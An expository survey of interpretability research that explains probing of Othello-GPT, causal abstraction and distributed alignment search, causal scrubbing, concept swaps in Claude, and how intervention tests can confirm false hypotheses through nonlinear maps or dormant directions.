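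Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was linear after all. They used the same network but trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), with an accuracy of 99.6%. For classifying discs as black or white, the best linear probe reached only 75.0% and the best two-layer probe reached 98.7%.

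The linear black-and-white probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = +1. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, and no such sum has the right sign in all four cases, but a two-layer probe can compute the product. The linear probes' score of about 75% is consistent with this. Roughly 53% of the squares in Li, Hopkins and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of the time.

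The right coding also made editing the board much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activation at each layer, in the direction of "mine", "yours" or "empty", instead of running many steps of gradient descent. This worked as well as the older method for changing a disc's colour (0.10 errors on average against 0.12) and better for erasing a disc (0.02 against 0.11). They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network computes the board in these terms.

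A probe tests both whether a network represents something and whether it encodes it in a particular way. If the researcher guesses the wrong encoding, the representation seems to be missing. If Li, Hopkins and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they could easily have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracks the board. They avoided this mistake by using a two-layer probe, but its results did not reveal that a much simpler description existed. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is absent, especially when the researcher has tried only one encoding. Later methods learn an alignment map instead of fixing the encoding in advance, but this creates other problems.

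### Does the network rely on the whole board?

The natural candidate algorithm for Othello is to work out the board and then find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network follows this order by comparing the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's most likely moves were exactly the legal ones. From around the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, which the algorithm can't explain, and this happened more often towards the end. The network may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms and uses the board in some of them.

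Another challenge comes from researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024. They concluded that it computes the board using "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game, according to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Each heuristic covers a small part of the board and may be wrong in some positions, so the network needs other heuristics to correct it.

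This counts against interpreting the probe results to mean that the network learned the rules of Othello as a person would state them. It counts less against the claim that the network represents the board, since many local rules can together compute the board correctly. An eight-layer transformer also has little alternative to such rules because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take a layer per move, up to 60. However, local rules may fail on unusual positions that a general procedure would handle, and testing a probe on ordinary games won't reveal these failures.

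Vafa and colleagues asked whether networks of this kind use the board when they learn something new. They argue that a network that has really learned the game should use the board to generalise from a few examples. So they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained network on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured whether the fine-tuned networks gave the same label to series of moves that lead to the same board, and whether they often gave different labels to series that lead to different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

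A transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. One not trained on the game scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training did not improve the first score and lowered the second. In the other four types of network, training improved the first score but lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the scores are lower because many different boards allow exactly the same moves, and a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between these boards. In all five types of network, fine-tuned predictions were more alike for two boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. Even when the predicted board contained errors, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. They describe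 the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

In the same paper, a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and fitted formulas to its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation.

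These results are compatible with the editing experiments, which tested how a fixed network predicts moves, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and tests how the network learns. The Othello test is also severe. A network that encodes each square separately will naturally treat two boards that differ in one square as similar, but the random labels give them unrelated answers. An untrained transformer also does surprisingly well, which suggests that the scores depend on more than knowledge of the game. In favour of the test, networks that scored better on it were also better at learning simple facts about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. At a minimum, Vafa and colleagues have shown that a network can predict legal moves well and still make little use of the full board when it learns another task.

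### What to ask of a probing claim

With language models, researchers usually can't calculate the right answer as they can in Othello, so the choice of baseline and test data matters more. The baselines should include a simple rule, such as linking each word to the next, and a network with random weights. If the probe fails, researchers should also report which other codings and probe classes they tried.

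A probe should be tested on words that were not in its training data. Otherwise, it could memorise, for instance, that "animal" is usually the more general word in a pair. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes to recognise synonyms, opposites, pairs in which one word is more general than the other, and unrelated pairs, with no word appearing in both the training and test pairs. Probes on the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 98% accurate for opposites but only 74% accurate for synonyms. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 73% and 54%. Guessing among the five categories would give about 20%.

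A control task should also match the shortcut the probe is most likely to take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

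The likely shortcuts are different for syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that structural probes may rely on statistical cues instead of abstract grammar. It examines how probes are affected by the distance between two words in the sentence, their depth in the syntax tree, and how improbable they are according to the model. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a probe that works only on nearby words could still score well.

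A probe can pass all these checks even if the model doesn't use the information, so testing whether it does requires an intervention. Diera and Scherp intervened by removing or adding features from a sparse network fitted to the activations, but they measured the effect on their probe instead of on the model's output. The changes reliably shifted the probe's answer in Llama 3.1, while the shifts in the smaller models were weak or unstable. They explicitly make no claim about any effect on the words the model predicts. In Othello-GPT, the edits changed the predicted moves, which is much better evidence that the network uses what the probe found.

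## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the structure

Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed the network's next move, but this tested only one representation. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing a whole candidate algorithm. It defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated system such as a neural network. If we change an intermediate value in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network, the two must still give the same answer.

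Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, applied the theory to hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is

y = ((a = b) = (c = d)).

The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, so it is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but False for (A, B, C, C). The obvious candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

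### Swapping one variable

In one example, the base input is (A, A, B, C). The first equality is True and the second is False, so the answer is False. In the source input, (D, E, F, F), the first equality is False and the second is True, so the answer is again False. If the algorithm runs on the base input but the first equality is given its value from the source, both equalities are False and the answer becomes True.

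The matching experiment on the network is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the first equality, then runs the network on the base input, overwrites that part with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the network outputs True, its output matches the algorithm's. The network can't have produced True by copying the source's answer, because that was False too.

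The researcher also needs an alignment map, which specifies the part of the activation that encodes each variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network built by hand for the same task, with 0s and 1s as the objects. Two units in its first layer compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Both are zero when a equals b, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The alignment map therefore assigns this pair of units to the first equality and interprets it as True when the units are equal.

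Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For one variable and n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where b is the base, s is the source, N(b, s) is the network's answer after the swap and A(b, s) is the algorithm's. The square bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. For k variables with k separate sources, the average runs over all nᵏ⁺¹ combinations, though in practice researchers use a random sample. An IIA of 1 for every variable means that all the swaps have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this way of working "what-then-where", since the researcher first decides what the algorithm is and then looks for its variables in the activations.

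### Finding the right coordinates

A swap can fail because the researcher has divided up the activation wrongly. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and answers True only if both are 1. Its two hidden units compute

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers True when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

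If h₁ encodes p, then replacing its value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) should make the output True. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the total after the swap is only 1.54 and the network outputs False. The network still has a separate representation of p despite this failure, because the hidden layer only rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activation back, its two coordinates are exactly p and q, and every swap works.

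Earlier tests assigned each variable to its own set of neurons and searched for the best assignment by trial and error. This approach misses any variable spread across neurons shared with other variables, and the search soon becomes impractical. Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

Their alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and how many coordinates to assign to each variable. An orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it, then turns the activation h into new coordinates, z = Rh. In a 16-unit layer, for example, the researcher could assign the first eight coordinates of z to the first equality and the other eight to the second. In larger layers, some coordinates are usually not assigned to any variable.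 *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

To train R, a program draws a base input and a source input and uses the candidate algorithm to calculate the correct answer after the swap. It then runs the network on both inputs and replaces the base activation with

h′ = Rᵀ(m ∘ Rhₛ + (1 − m) ∘ Rh_b),

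where hₛ and h_b are the source and base activations, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and m is 1 for the coordinates of the chosen variable and 0 for the rest. So the program rotates both activations, copies one block of coordinates across, and rotates the result back. The later layers then produce an answer, and gradient descent adjusts R to bring that answer closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

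The last step is to hold R fixed and calculate the IIA on swaps that training did not include, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. Otherwise, a high IIA could mean only that R has fitted the training examples.

### Two perfect scores with different meanings

Geiger and colleagues trained a feed-forward network with three layers on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector, and the network reached 100% accuracy on objects it had never seen. They then used DAS to test the obvious algorithm against two alternatives. One represents only the first equality and leaves everything else to the final step. The other represents only the identity of the first object. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly. With 16 units in a layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the IIA was as follows:

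| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. The first layer therefore encodes the two equalities in a form that the rest of the network uses as the algorithm predicts. By the third layer, swapping the equalities no longer has the predicted effect, presumably because the network has already combined them into an answer. Swapping the first object's identity doesn't have the predicted effect in any layer. The algorithm that represents only the first equality is compatible with the one that represents both, since a network that represents both equalities also represents the first.

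Geiger and colleagues also looked for the two equalities in separate sets of neurons. Their best first-layer score was 0.60 by trial and error, and 0.73 by rounding the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of single neurons. Someone who had tried only these methods might have rejected a correct hypothesis. The DAS scores are the best of three runs. Geiger and colleagues describe them as scores on the training data, although they mention a separate test set of 19,200 examples in an appendix.

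The second experiment used a BERT model that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", but "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments". The candidate algorithm checks whether the first of the two differing words implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation, and it reverses the first result if they do. The algorithm scored a perfect 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers with 256 coordinates for each variable, compared with 0.67 in layer 7 and 0.86 in layer 11.

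Geiger and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the block of coordinates assigned to the relation between the words, to test whether they could swap the identity of a single word there. The swap worked with an IIA of 0.98, so the block held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. In the hierarchical equality network, the same test on the first equality scored only 0.51, so that network seems to have discarded the objects and kept the relation. A perfect IIA for a relation therefore doesn't show whether the network stores the relation itself or the objects it can be computed from.

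### Four ways to check a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following language model. They knew of no earlier work that had applied such tests to a large general-purpose language model. The task was to output "yes" if a price fell between two amounts and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

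They changed DAS to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs, so that they didn't have to repeat the search for many block sizes in a vector of 4,096 entries. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

Wu and colleagues wrote down four candidate algorithms. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The second adds a variable for whether the price is below the upper limit. The third calculates the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is close enough to it, and the fourth stores the range as a single variable.

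All four give the right answer to any ordinary prompt, but they predict different results from a swap. Suppose the question in the base prompt is whether $4 is between $2 and $8, and the question in the source prompt is whether $1 is between $3 and $9. The source price is below its lower limit, and swapping that fact into the base changes the answer from yes to no. Swapping in the source's midpoint instead moves the base's midpoint from $5 to $6. The answer stays yes because the price is then $2 from the midpoint, within the $3 allowed.

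| Candidate algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Lower and upper limits | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Range as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The baselines differ because some swaps change the correct answer less often than others. The two successful algorithms score 36 to 40 points above their baselines, while the other two score 10 to 12 points above theirs. An IIA of 0.72 would have looked respectable if Wu and colleagues had tested only one algorithm and reported no baseline. The successful algorithms scored highly only at particular places in the network, peaking around layer 10 shortly after the model had processed the price, and again at the final token. This suggests that the model copies the result to the final token before answering.

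Wu and colleagues also tested whether the learned rotation worked on new prompts. A rotation trained only on the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. For the algorithm with both limits, the IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These checks matter because the search can also produce fairly high scores on untrained networks. A rotation that had only pushed Alpaca towards "Yes" should have failed when the answers changed.

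They argue that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". Alpaca's scores are lower, partly because the model gets some prompts wrong, which the candidate algorithms never do. A low score would not show that the structure is absent, since the model might encode it nonlinearly or use an algorithm nobody has thought of.

### Removing what the hypothesis calls irrelevant

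An interchange intervention leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged, so the network may depend on information there that the algorithm omits. With a subnetwork circuit, the omitted part is most of the model. In 2022, for example, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a subnetwork circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. In this task, a language model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a basket to" and has to continue with "Anna". A simple algorithm would find the two names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To measure what the circuit did by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other component with its average over the dataset.

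*Causal Scrubbing*, published the same year by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to removing a component by replacing its activation with an average. The later layers may never normally receive that value, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Setting the activation to zero has the same problem. Causal scrubbing instead uses the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input, which is realistic but carries no information about the current input.

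In a single run, the method makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows. For hierarchical equality, suppose the reference input is (A, A, B, C). Under the hypothesis, all that matters in the first block of coordinates is whether the first two objects match, so we can replace that block with its value on any input whose first two objects match, such as (G, G, H, K). We can also replace the second block with its value on any input whose last two objects differ, and any unassigned coordinates with their values on any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer False.

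The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each step it asks which earlier values the hypothesis treats as important. For each of these it draws a random input that agrees with the reference input on that value, and then repeats the process further back. It feeds the unimportant values from an unrelated random input. Averaging the loss over many such runs gives the score:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss).

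A score of 100% means scrubbing did not reduce the model's performance, and 0% means the model performed no better than it would against randomly shuffled labels.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Part of the explanation was that two attention heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when it detailed how the first check works, and 84% when it detailed the second. With both, it recovered only 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements and so has more ways to fail. The full version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs.

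The second test was on induction heads in a two-layer model. In the standard account, one head records which token came before each position, and the induction head uses that record to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. This account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. A revised account recovered 86%. It let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed more information from the first layer to reach it, and treated separately three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The standard account was partly right, but it omitted much of what the model was doing.

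Causal scrubbing can still accept an incomplete explanation. In the circuit for indirect object identification, some heads make the model less likely to predict the correct name, though they may be useful on other text, where copying a name would be a mistake. If an explanation leaves these heads out, scrubbing disrupts them, which improves the model's performance and makes the explanation look more complete than it is. The method also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset.

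Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented that the main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up such work within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and thought researchers should judge their techniques by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic (such as addition on a clock face) had held up well under the test. The percentages are hard to interpret. One of the researchers admitted to being "pretty confused" about them, and it isn't clear whether an explanation that recovers 86% is nearly right or missing the most interesting part.

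### Swapping concepts in Claude

DAS learns a new rotation for every hypothesis, which increases the risk of finding one that works by chance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating a vector for each token in the vocabulary once, before any test. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some repeated on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

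For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activation affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix gives one vector per token. Moving the activation along a token's vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token, now or later. To see which concepts are active, a researcher compares the activation with all the vectors and lists the tokens whose vectors match it best.

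To swap two concepts, the researcher finds the coefficients c₁ and c₂ of their vectors v₁ and v₂ in the activation h and exchanges them:

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂.

Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

The first prediction was that the model's unspoken intermediate steps would appear among these vectors, and that changing a step would change the answer. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention a spider, but "spider" appears in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap changed the top answer to the one that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

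The vector for "ant" might contain some of the vector for "6", in which case the experiment would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only by bringing in the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

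They also predicted that the same vector would serve many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But over 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps were most reliable for countries and worked poorly for number words, whose vectors were only weakly active before the swap. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or the vectors for number words don't match its own representation of them.

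Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these vectors matter more than other directions that encode the same concept. For each intermediate concept, they made a separate representation by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, then split this into a combination of up to 25 token vectors and a remainder. The token vectors accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping them changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the token vectors at their original values. Much of the remainder's effect therefore seems to pass through the token vectors in later layers.

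The method is less informative about concepts that take more than one token. Many interventions also fail, and unlike DAS, the method doesn't include an algorithm that predicts the model's answer to every swap. Outside confirmation is limited so far, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

The most informative tests were those in which Gurnee and colleagues expected a swap to have no effect. They gave the model passages in a language that the text never named. For one passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into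 the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally easy to read from the activations in all these tasks, so a probe would have found it every time. Changing it affected only the tasks in which the model had to name the language or reason from it.

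## How intervention tests can confirm a false hypothesis

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a candidate algorithm's variables by rotating a network's activations. Causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, and a researcher who suspects that a network encodes something nonlinearly has a reason to try other functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. Each swap then has the effect it would have in the algorithm, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect however the network solves the task, and the test can't show whether the hypothesis is true.

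### How the alignment map can do the algorithm's work

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of a system that solves the hierarchical equality task with two intermediate variables. The first, d₁, records whether the first two objects match. The second, d₂, is the final answer, which the output copies. No variable records whether the last two objects match, but we can recover this by checking whether d₁ and d₂ agree. The pair (d₁, d₁ = d₂) therefore contains both equalities and is just another way to write the same state.

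Suppose d₁ is True and d₂ is False, so the new coordinates are (True, False). Replacing the first equality with False gives (False, False). When we convert back, d₁ is False and must differ from d₂, so d₂ is True. The output becomes True, as the algorithm with two equalities predicts. Changing d₁ in the original system would not have changed the output. The conversion performed the step that compares the two equalities.

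The theorem generalises this trick. Its five assumptions are as follows:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
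- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer without a tie. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this in theory, but they seem to be able to produce all their tokens in practice.
- The network is deep and wide enough to assign each variable its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
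- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activations can occur at a layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can encode each activation in such a way that any one coordinate identifies the whole activation. Since different inputs produce different activations, one coordinate is also enough to identify the input, and any variable in the algorithm can be calculated from the input. The first coordinate therefore encodes the first equality only in the sense that it determines every variable in the algorithm.

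A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the rest from the base. No ordinary activation has this mixed code, because no two activations share the value of any coordinate. The map can therefore convert the mixed code back into any activation not already in use. The mixed code identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network produce that output. Small changes to this activation leave the output the same, so there are always enough unused activations to choose from.

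With the earlier base input (A, A, B, C) and source input (D, E, F, F), swapping the first equality makes the algorithm's answer True, so the map converts the mixed code into some activation that makes the network output True. This only requires the network to retain its input and be able to output True, not to represent either equality separately. A rotation is more constrained, because fixing how it converts a few codes fixes how it converts all the others.

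Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the transitions between them. According to Geiger and colleagues, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too lax. David Chalmers proposed that the system must also break down into parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that even this stricter condition is too lax if an arbitrary function may define the parts. Geiger and colleagues also warn that lax mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They think that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

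### High scores from untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with a reversible neural network of adjustable complexity. They compared the learned maps with DAS's linear maps and with the original coordinates.

In a small feed-forward network trained on hierarchical equality, the linear maps again worked well in the first layer and poorly in the third, but the nonlinear map gave close to perfect IIA in all three layers. The conclusion that the network has combined the equalities by the third layer therefore depends on assuming that it would encode them linearly.

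They then ran the test on networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, even though the networks had not learned any algorithm. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The nonlinear map did not always succeed. For the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network retained the object's identity but the map was too small to use it.

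The second set of experiments tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm with models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at all sizes. After full training, it was less accurate for the two small models, possibly because their activations for different inputs had become too similar for the map to distinguish reliably.

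A model that fails the task can still have a high IIA because IIA measures its answers after a swap, when the alignment map has already changed the activation. The theorem doesn't cover these results, since it applies only to networks that answer correctly without a swap.

In copies of the 410-million-parameter model from different stages of training, IIA depended heavily on the map's complexity. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but maps with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

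### How far the result reaches

Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. They share the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy, since their scores follow what the model can do, but say they cannot justify it formally.

The paper describes the theorem's map as a form of extreme overfitting, because it uses perfect information about the network and every input. The learned maps were somewhat less extreme, since they worked on test sentences outside the training data. But the IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training, so a researcher who had tested the map on new names would have rejected it. This makes the result less damaging for careful experiments, although the evidence comes from a single task.

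Sutter and colleagues call the remaining problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss nonlinear representations if they allow only linear maps, but they can confirm any hypothesis if they allow any map. There is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against IIA. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the debate about how powerful a probe should be, which they say was never settled. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features.

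### When a rotation misleads

A linear map can also produce a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations along one direction can change a network's output even when the network doesn't use that direction to do the task.

Two coordinates are enough to see why. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second coordinate determines the output but is 0 on every input. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0). Swapping along a direction v of length 1 gives

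h′ = h_b + (v·hₛ − v·h_b)v.

If v = (1, 1)/√2, then v·hₛ is 1/√2 and v·h_b is −1/√2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). The new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the second coordinate is now 1 and the output changes. Swapping either coordinate alone would not have changed the output, because the network ignores the first and the second is the same for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first coordinate causally disconnected and one like the second dormant.

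The effect can look exactly like a successful interchange intervention. In their three-unit example, an input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third unit. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3. Swapping the third unit would give the same output, but this intervention didn't change that unit. The same holds for any pair of inputs, so the IIA would be perfect.

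A transformer's feed-forward layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers has 3,072 hidden units but writes a vector of only 768 entries to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, or three-quarters, have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. According to an earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names to the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The feed-forward layer in between seemed to contribute little, but DAS found a direction there that appeared to encode the order of the names.

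They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, which is normally about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. On this measure, 0% means no change, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name. They compared the suspect direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream:

| Part of the activation swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
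|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears when we remove a component that can't influence the output. Swapping the entire layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, the three results are similar. (No direction there is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three most important later heads can't read.)

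The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the one in the residual stream, so a researcher who looked only at IIA would not have been misled here. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that halving the model's preference is a large effect for one component. Their experiments on facts are more worrying, because swapping along a direction found by DAS could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the entire layer had a negligible effect.

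Testing on new inputs doesn't expose this problem. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on sentences whose names, objects, places and templates weren't used in training, and the illusory direction still had its effect. Replacing the layer's weights with random ones was more revealing. DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the layer's training can't have made the direction work.

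They expect the illusion to be common, though they demonstrated it in only two kinds of task. It should be possible wherever two components communicate through the residual stream with an unused feed-forward layer between them, an arrangement that earlier studies of subnetwork circuits have often found.

The illusion may also explain why a fact can be edited in layers that do not seem to store it. A method called ROME can replace a fact that a language model has learned by slightly changing the weights of one layer, and Hase and colleagues had found that it works even in such layers. Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. The edit may work by activating a dormant direction, so its success is not evidence that the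 layer stored the fact.

### Is it really an illusion?

Another way to describe the two-coordinate example is that the network represents the input twice, with opposite effects on the output. The activation (−1, 0) is the sum of (−½, −½) and (−½, ½), which lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each would change the output on its own, but their effects cancel. The swap changes only one of the two representations. On this description, the direction (1, 1)/√2 would be a real part of the network's computation.

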